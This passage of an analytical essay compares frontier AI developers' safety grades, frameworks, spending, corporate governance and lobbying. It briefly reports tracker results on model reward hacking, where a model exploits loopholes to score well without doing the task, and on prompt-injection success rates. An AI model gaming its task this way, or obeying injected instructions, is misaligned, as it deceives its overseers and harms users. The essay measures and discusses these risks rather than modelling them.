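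## Differences in safety policies and safety spending

Some determinists think developers differ mainly in what they announce, and safety policies are largely announcements. A policy is easy to write, and the company that wrote it usually judges its own compliance. Spending would be better evidence, but developers publish so little about it that most comparisons rely on the policies.

### Grades for nine companies

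The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers the eight developers already described and Z.ai, a Chinese company that also releases open weights. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every category. A company's overall score is the average of its six category scores. In early December the institute listed no later edition on its website.

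The grades follow the American school system, in which an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing.

| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
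| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie on risk assessment, which covers how they test their models for dangerous capabilities. They are furthest apart on governance, where Anthropic gets a B and Google DeepMind a C-. The pass mark makes some companies look more different than they are. xAI fails and Alibaba passes, but their scores differ by only 0.22 points, less than the difference between a C and a C+.

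The companies are most alike on existential safety, meaning their preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. Six of the nine got an F, and the best grade was a D+. According to the reviewers, even the top three had no explicit strategy for such AI, and they scored above the rest mainly because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers.

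A determinist would expect this pattern, in which companies differ on easy measures, such as publishing the standing instructions they give their chatbots, and all do badly on the problem that might require them to slow down. But they would also all do badly, with or without competition, if nobody yet knew how to control such systems. Six companies also get the lowest possible grade in this category, so the grades can't show how those six differ.

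### How far to trust the grades

The index relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing companies that do little from those that disclose little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The five companies that answered the questionnaire (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also supplies evidence that can raise a grade, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. In at least one apparent mistake, the questionnaire results list an answer about Google's Gemini models under OpenAI's name as well as Google's.

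The current harms category, which combines test results with each company's record of incidents, probably depends least on disclosure. Alibaba and Z.ai get a C- in this category, just below the C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although overall they trail Google DeepMind by more than a full grade. So part of the overall gap between the American leaders and these two Chinese companies probably comes from differences in what they publish. The institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because the state regulates them differently, for example by requiring security assessments before release.

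xAI and Mistral also fail on current harms, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the low grades. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. Meta got a D- in this category, partly because of a jury's $375 million verdict over children's safety. That is well below its other grades, except for existential safety.

Another objection is that the panel worries a lot about catastrophic risk. The institute exists partly to reduce such risks, and it chose the reviewers. They include Stuart Russell, who directs a centre for research on keeping AI compatible with human interests, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Someone who thinks these risks are imaginary could ignore the existential safety grades, and someone who distrusts disclosure could ignore the information-sharing grades.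 Averaging the remaining letter grades leaves the companies in almost the same order in both cases. The only change is that Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai, which it was practically tied with. This check doesn't answer the objection if the reviewers' views affected their grades in every category.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework isn't suited to its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It presumably meant its open weights. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and no company can do that once the weights are public. But open weights don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework, as Meta has done, or from answering a questionnaire, as Z.ai did. Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments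 from the 2024 Seoul summit, which ask each developer to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but it hasn't published a safety framework.

### Tests of the models themselves

Testing the models is a better check than a second transparency ranking, such as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which would also rely on disclosure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, in December 2026.

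One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8 percent.

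Google did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest rates. Anthropic's models were close behind. An open-weight model from Nvidia came last, at 94.3 percent.

These results match the index on xAI but not on the order of the leaders. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on reward hacking, and Google is either best or among the worst, depending on the hazard. Part of Google's inconsistency may come from comparing different models, since Flash belongs to a cheaper line than Argon and Carbon. Z.ai ranked fifth in the index, but its model was among the worst for reward hacking.

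Gray Swan also found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, so the low grades of open-weight developers probably reflect more than the panel's preferences. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It has developed 12 other benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia still did not score well on prompt injection.

The developers therefore differ in more than their written policies. But both of these faults bother paying customers, so a developer could score well without being willing to accept a loss to protect anyone else, and one that scores poorly may only be behind technically.

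### What the frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai have signed only more general commitments. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's descriptions from early June 2026 to compare the five frameworks and the outside testing that goes with them.

| | Harm the framework aims to prevent | Required safeguards | Outside testing | Clause about rivals |
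|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses; a separate policy covers more extreme risks | Specific protections against weapons misuse; mostly monitoring, research and reports for AI sabotage | Promises outside reviews; little testing in practice | Yes, tied to its lead |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Stricter controls at "High" capability; a halt at "Critical" until safeguards are ready | Broad, with payment for some testers | Yes, tied to rivals' safeguards |
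| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, without a figure | Levels of security against theft, matched to capability | Some, with payment; no formal audit | None quoted |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes, without a figure | Mitigations before further development or release | Some; no audit | None quoted |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | General measures such as filters and safety training | No audit body | None quoted |

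Developers define harm very differently. OpenAI's financial threshold is more than a hundred times xAI's. But companies aren't entirely free to choose these figures. A California law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic's compliance framework uses similar figures. Anthropic reserves its older Responsible Scaling Policy for worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. Laws like SB 53 can make frameworks more alike even if competition has no effect on them.

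After defining harm, a company also has to decide which capabilities would make that harm likely. Most frameworks describe these capabilities in words, which leaves a lot to judgement. Meta uses test scores for hacking but discloses none for chemical and biological weapons. xAI sets numerical limits for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control, but its framework doesn't specify which safeguards follow if a model exceeds them. The reviewers called these thresholds "effectively non-binding".

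Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations are more demanding. For example, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that its models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known types of chemical and biological weapon, Anthropic itself promises only to keep or improve its current protections. This implies that Anthropic thinks a company acting alone can't or shouldn't do everything that safety requires.

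The institute also asked companies how far they had put their frameworks into practice. Google DeepMind answered "fully", Anthropic and Meta "substantially", and OpenAI said the work was still in progress. These answers can't be used to rank the companies, because a less demanding framework is easier to carry out in full. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body when a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, while Google DeepMind said it aims to share such information with governments where appropriate.

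Anthropic makes stronger commitments to outside testing than OpenAI, but OpenAI's outside testing has been stronger in practice. Anthropic's framework provides for outside reviews of its procedures and risk reports, but one reviewer saw "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". OpenAI used a wider range of outside testers, although they finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Those tests would have come too late if the main danger were a model misbehaving inside the company.

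This comparison is already becoming outdated. *AI #197* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI has since agreed to at least some form of embedded outside evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they all comply, the American developers will differ less on outside checks because of government pressure.

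### Promises that depend on rivals

Two of the frameworks openly make the company's duties depend on its competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". One of the index's reviewers thought all the developers' frameworks work this way, but the Future of Life Institute quotes such wording only from these two. Google DeepMind no longer promises any pauses in its current framework, so it doesn't need such a clause for them.

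Anthropic's clause resembles the race model, in which the leader's safety depends on its lead, so determinists can cite it as strong evidence. But the clause only specifies when Anthropic must delay, and the company can still choose to delay at other times. It put off pretraining in November even though its rivals were close. The policy also lets Anthropic decide what counts as a significant lead.

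OpenAI can use its clause only if it publicly acknowledges the change, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 percent of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 20 percent. OpenAI could argue that it may now block 30 percent, because anyone it refuses can go to the rival. This is a version of the excuse that a rival would have done it anyway, which doesn't work for an AI system that escapes control. Read literally, the clause therefore gives OpenAI more freedom to relax its defences against misuse than its defences against loss of control.

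Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, says companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than OpenAI's wording, which allows weaker safeguards only if they don't increase the overall risk. But OpenAI itself would judge whether they do, probably while losing customers to the rival in question.

Conditional promises can also help keep standards up. If every leading developer had a clause like OpenAI's and began with strong safeguards, no company would have grounds to relax its safeguards first. But a single careless release could give all the others grounds to relax theirs, so the arrangement depends heavily on the least careful company with a competitive model.

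The clauses show that Anthropic and OpenAI expect competition to limit them in some circumstances, but not that it already has. OpenAI's clause would be pointless if rivals had already forced its safeguards down to their level, so the company evidently thought it could be more careful than some of its competitors, at least for a while. Companies also like flexible promises for reasons unrelated to competition, and citing competitors to justify that flexibility sounds better than saying they might change their minds.

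### What companies spend

The differences would be much harder to dismiss as talk if some developers clearly spent a larger share of their resources on safety than others, but nobody outside the companies can show this. The institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai's team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing the model's restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving their sizes. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

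Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. This is a large change, but its significance depends on how many people worked on safety before and how many still work on capabilities. Companies may also count different jobs as safety work, since some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, improves both the model's safety and its commercial value.

The most specific recent figure is for computing power. In August OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI would do about 17 percent less of that work. The system's share of the company's total costs could be far smaller. If it covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add 2 percent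 to total computing. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring.

That 20 percent isn't comparable with the roughly 5 percent that classifiers add to the cost of running some Anthropic models, because OpenAI's figure covers its riskiest work and Anthropic's covers answering customers. Neither figure includes the cost of safety research.

A developer may also never deliver the share it announced. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept this promise and turned down the team's requests for more computing power. The team still published research, including an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source told Fortune that the shortage had held back the team's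 more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI's grants are easier to check but hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, with at least $1 billion due within a year of March 2026. That money is for curing disease and making society more resilient to AI, and the published totals don't show how much will go to safety research.

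The amount of research a company publishes is also an imperfect measure of its safety spending. OpenAI started a blog for its alignment work in December 2025, with studies on subjects such as training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour. Google DeepMind has published a long technical plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and Anthropic publishes work on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. But a company can do a lot of safety research and keep it private, so the number of papers depends as much on openness as on spending. Research that a company does publish also helps its rivals.

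Even detailed figures can make a safety restriction look like a bigger sacrifice than it was. In August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But OpenAI gave its other models 17.2 percent more, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

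## Differences in company structure and lobbying

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Several frontier developers have changed this arrangement, either to protect a mission from investors or to keep a founder in charge. If these changes work, a developer can keep spending on safety after its investors want it to stop. A determinist would expect the changes to fail once enough money is at stake.

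### Who can overrule management

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appoints the commercial company's directors and can remove them. So that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not block its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI also agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions. A committee of the foundation can stop a release, though it is not known to have done so against management's wishes. But talks with the attorneys general led OpenAI to drop its plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025.

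The agreement may not last. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but has since held back. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) links the delay to mounting safety risks, while Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI wants to see how the market receives Anthropic first.

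Google DeepMind has no comparable protection from its owner. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and Google turned them down in 2021. Alphabet's board and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose special shares give them roughly half the votes, have the final say. Employees have changed a decision at least once. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

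Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders together can't outvote him. Activist shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Litigation and regulators can evidently pressure Zuckerberg despite his voting control.

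Elon Musk controls SpaceX and therefore xAI. xAI started as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. No known body inside either company could stop Musk from releasing a model or force him to release one.

Liang Wenfeng has similar power at DeepSeek, because he runs the hedge fund that paid for it and most of his new investors can't vote. The Chinese government can still influence him. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that the attempt failed and delayed the model. The officials wanted to reduce China's dependence on American chips, a goal that has little to do with safety.

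### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal right to do this. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board gave in, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, lost their seats.

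This is probably the determinists' best evidence about company structure. Directors with a duty to humanity used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and the staff and a rich partner reversed the decision in less than a week. Competition for scarce researchers made the staff's threat to leave credible. If nine in ten employees can leave for an equally well-funded employer, a board that dismisses the chief executive could be left without a working company.

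However, the crisis is a less clear test of whether a board can protect safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later gave an account in which safety mattered more. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman had also objected to a paper in which she and her co-authors compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic and praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot.

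But the directors never asked the staff to choose between safety and a release. They gave almost no explanation, and nobody knows how many of the 700 would have signed if the board had published evidence that a product was dangerous. The crisis shows that legal control isn't enough when most of the staff oppose its use and can leave together. A board with staff support might do much better, since Google's employees pushed their company towards more restraint in 2018.

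### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI almost three years before the crisis and had designed a different safeguard. They started with a public benefit corporation and added a trust with a special class of shares (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust now elects four of the seven directors. It can't dismiss Dario Amodei itself (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but the four directors it elects could outvote the other three and dismiss him.

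People have argued for years about whether the trust has real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, gave a more favourable reading of the charter, finding that the company can't disempower the trust while the trust keeps its special stock. In June 2026 Fortune still said that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

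The November listing strengthened the founders' position. Through Founder LLC, the seven founders hold one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can decide. Based on the holdings listed there, the founders own only about 13 percent of the outstanding shares. They don't vote on the trust's four directors, but thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing them to overrule the trust if the employees agree. OpenAI's employees prevailed in 2023 without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on certain matters, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

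The trust is not known to have overruled Anthropic's management. This could mean that the trust is weak, or that the founders and the trustees haven't yet disagreed about anything important. The trustees include former Federal Reserve head Ben Bernanke and national security expert Richard Fontaine. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not one that specialises in AI safety.

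The founders' control also reduces outside scrutiny. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling owner from some of its rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

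On the whole, the structure protects the founders' judgement from investors, whether they decide to race or to wait. The trust should matter more later, because the founders' special share starts to expire when two or fewer of them or their successors remain.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", and that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. It still priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed the first day at $97.17.

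The strong demand suggests that a promise of restraint doesn't stop a company from raising money, but investors may have doubted that the restraint would cost them much. Warnings in a prospectus also protect a company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what its managers intend. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, who notes that companies commonly list many risks. But Anthropic's list is unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX.

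Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. It also said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. The draft they reviewed didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety. The company had said separately that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing power in a sample week in July. But one week is a small sample, the company chose the week, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a rival. Anthropic also told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI, which would make caution partly a commercial strategy.

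A determinist could cite Anthropic's prospectus as evidence that competition limits delays. In it, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the last reported quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic can postpone one training run, as it did in November, but its income depends on not doing so very often.

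The clearest sacrifice in the prospectus is Anthropic's decision not to develop image and video generators, which the company said it made so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all offered image generators. But Anthropic is short of computing power, and programmers pay it well for text and code, so a company with no interest in safety might have made the same choice.

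Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. It also reduces the founders' own wealth. At the offer price, each of them held about $20 billion of stock, or roughly $4 billion after the 80 percent they have pledged to charity. Voting control doesn't reduce Anthropic's spending commitments either, and The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of these falls due within 12 months. The founders therefore need continued revenue from customers to be able to ignore impatient investors.

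### Positions on AI laws

Developers also try to change the rules they compete under. The table lists their public positions on the main American measures. Federal preemption is when a national law overrides state laws.

| Measure | What it does or would do | In favour | Against, or wanting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, audits and a means of shutdown for the most expensive models; vetoed in September 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
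| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; law since September 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar duties, with faster incident reports; signed in December 2025 | Anthropic; OpenAI by the time of signing | Unclear |
| SB 315, Illinois | Transparency duties; passed in early 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear |
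| SB 813, California | State-approved private bodies that certify developers' safety practices | Unclear | Unclear |
| AB 1405, California | A state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct | Unclear | Unclear |
| Federal preemption | One national set of rules in place of state laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state rules in 2025, but wants a federal transparency standard |

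The developers disagreed most sharply over SB 1047. Anthropic didn't support the original bill and asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had happened. They made many of these changes, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the most expensive models and a smaller one might be just as dangerous.

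In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic initially backed transparency laws such as SB 53. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless costs and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

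SB 813 resembles one version of this proposal, in which the government licenses private organisations to evaluate models. But a developer that supported the bill wouldn't necessarily be making a sacrifice, because its first version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would mostly impose requirements on auditors.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction as Anthropic. According to Grande (2026), the leaders of both companies separately repeated their calls for tighter rules on 30 November 2026. The companies still disagree on some points, and their executives' political donations in 2026 differed more than their statements did.

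### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the November elections. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported the results before officials had called two of the races involving Leading the Future.

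| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $80 million | $125 million |
| Spent on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future won more often largely because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost several of the riskier races it entered, including that of the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. Two allied committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. But Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary even though Public First spent almost twice as much on it as his opponents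 in the AI industry did.

Both networks became cautious as the public turned against AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and that, by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million in September, according to *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation).

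Anthropic made its political donations as a company, whereas OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave their own money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, put the couple's total at $50 million, most of it for Republican campaigns. These donations shouldn't be treated as OpenAI's official policy, but a company whose president pays to defeat legislators who wrote AI safety laws can't expect everyone to believe its calls for regulation. OpenAI could answer that it wants strong national rules and that state laws get in the way. Meta set up its own political committees in 2025, including one for California's state elections.

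Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about seven times as much as Public First. He has many other interests in Washington, though, so the total is weak evidence of his views on AI safety.

These sums are tiny for the companies, even though they are large for politics. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.1 percent of its revenue over the 12 months to September. Competition could hardly force a developer to give up such a small expense, so a determinist can accept that developers lobby for different things and still say that developers have no choice about anything expensive.

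### Whether support for regulation is self-interest

In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by scaring people. He meant that Anthropic wanted to shape regulation to benefit itself at its competitors' expense.

Anthropic certainly has motives for this. It had already published a safety framework before SB 53 required one, so the law added little to its costs and more to those of less careful rivals. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety tests that its rival skips. A law that requires both to run the tests removes the careful developer's disadvantage at no extra cost to it. Anthropic also faces cheap competition from open-weight models, which trail closed ones by only about four months, according to a research institute cited by Yeni Şafak. The Chinese company Moonshot sells one at half the price of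 Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic would gain from a law that made such models harder to release. An industry-wide speed limit would also help whichever company was ahead by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

A defender of Anthropic can reply that it has backed rules that threaten it more than its rivals. Anthropic told investors that substantially all its revenue comes from AI. Google and Meta also have advertising revenue, so if a regulator blocked every company's next model for six months, Anthropic could lose a large part of its income while Alphabet would lose only a small part. Mandatory outside testing would also require a bigger change from Anthropic than from OpenAI, which used a wider range of outside testers up to summer 2026. Even the speed limits might hurt Anthropic more than most, since thezvi describes the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI.

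Anthropic asked for a less expensive version of SB 1047, which is hard to explain either as an attempt to burden its rivals with paperwork or as putting safety above everything. A company with the first aim would have asked for a more expensive bill, and one with the second would probably have supported the stricter version.

The proposed power to block releases is the best example of a rule that could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, but a company risks little by supporting a law that Congress may never pass. The laws that Anthropic helped to pass mostly require things it was already doing. So nobody has shown that Anthropic accepted a real competitive loss for the sake of regulation. Its critics haven't shown that it acted in bad faith either, because a developer has good reason to want the same rules for everyone whether it wants to be careful without falling behind or only wants to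 burden its rivals.

Critics also worry that regulation would shut out smaller firms, because many of its costs are the same for firms of any size. Suppose testing, audits and strong security cost $50 million a year. That is about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue but half the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. Investors might refuse to back the startup, and the large developers would then face fewer new rivals.

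SB 53 largely avoids this problem. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Firms competing at the frontier can afford to comply, since a cost of $50 million would be less than 1 percent of the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Amodei's outline for mandatory testing, however, mentions a computation threshold but no revenue threshold. A computation threshold alone will catch smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If a training run at the threshold costs $100 million now and the price halves every two years, it will cost $25 million in four years, when many more companies will be able to pay for one.

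Binding rules would probably be hardest on developers that release open weights, whatever their size. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. A release of open weights can't be reversed, so a regulator would have to be much surer that the model was safe before allowing it. This would burden Meta and Alibaba as well as Mistral, and favour Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed. There is a good safety reason for treating the two kinds of release differently, so the advantage to Anthropic doesn't by itself make the rule a bad one.

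## Whether the differences show choice or only different circumstances

Frontier developers behave differently, but this counts against competitive determinism only if they face similar pressure. A determinist can point to at least five differences in their circumstances: place in the race, type of customer, a parent company's profits, national law, and how much a company can earn from a reputation for safety.

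### Five differences in circumstances

A developer's place in the race probably explains more of the differences than any other factor. A developer with a long lead can wait without falling behind, as in the race model, and Anthropic had such a lead when it withheld Mythos. The top three grades in the AI Safety Index also went to companies at or near the front, while Mistral, probably the furthest behind, came last. Developers that trail have less reason to hold a model back, because stronger ones are already on sale. A trailing developer may therefore look careless next to a leader, even if it would have made the same choice with the leader's model.

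But a lead can't explain why Anthropic put off pretraining in November, when its rivals were close. A determinist could answer that Anthropic could afford to wait because it had just raised more than $107 billion. That may be true, but Google could also afford to wait, and it isn't known to have postponed any training for safety.

Customer demand explains some of the test results. Businesses that give AI agents access to their files worry about prompt injection, and Anthropic's models resist it well. By one estimate, Anthropic receives more than half of all business spending on model APIs. The antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok would have done more damage to a company that sold mainly to banks. However, Alibaba also serves businesses through its cloud, and it got a D-. Customer demand also doesn't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon, which was a customer.

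Google and Meta can both pay for a delay out of advertising revenue, which should make caution easier, yet Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, and Anthropic, which has no parent company, did better than either. Advertising revenue may help explain why Meta could give away the weights of its Llama models, but Google also has plenty of it and does not release Gemini's weights.

A company's wealth can also affect how careful it is, because a lawsuit can't take more than the company owns. Trout lists this limit, "judgment-proofness," among the things that distort companies' incentives. If an accident did $50 billion of damage, a company worth $20 billion could lose at most $20 billion, so managers who counted only the company's own losses would ignore 60 percent of the harm. Mistral, which investors valued at more than €21 billion in September, is in roughly that position, and its F is consistent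 with this explanation. But xAI also got an F, and it belongs to a company that raised $75 billion in June.

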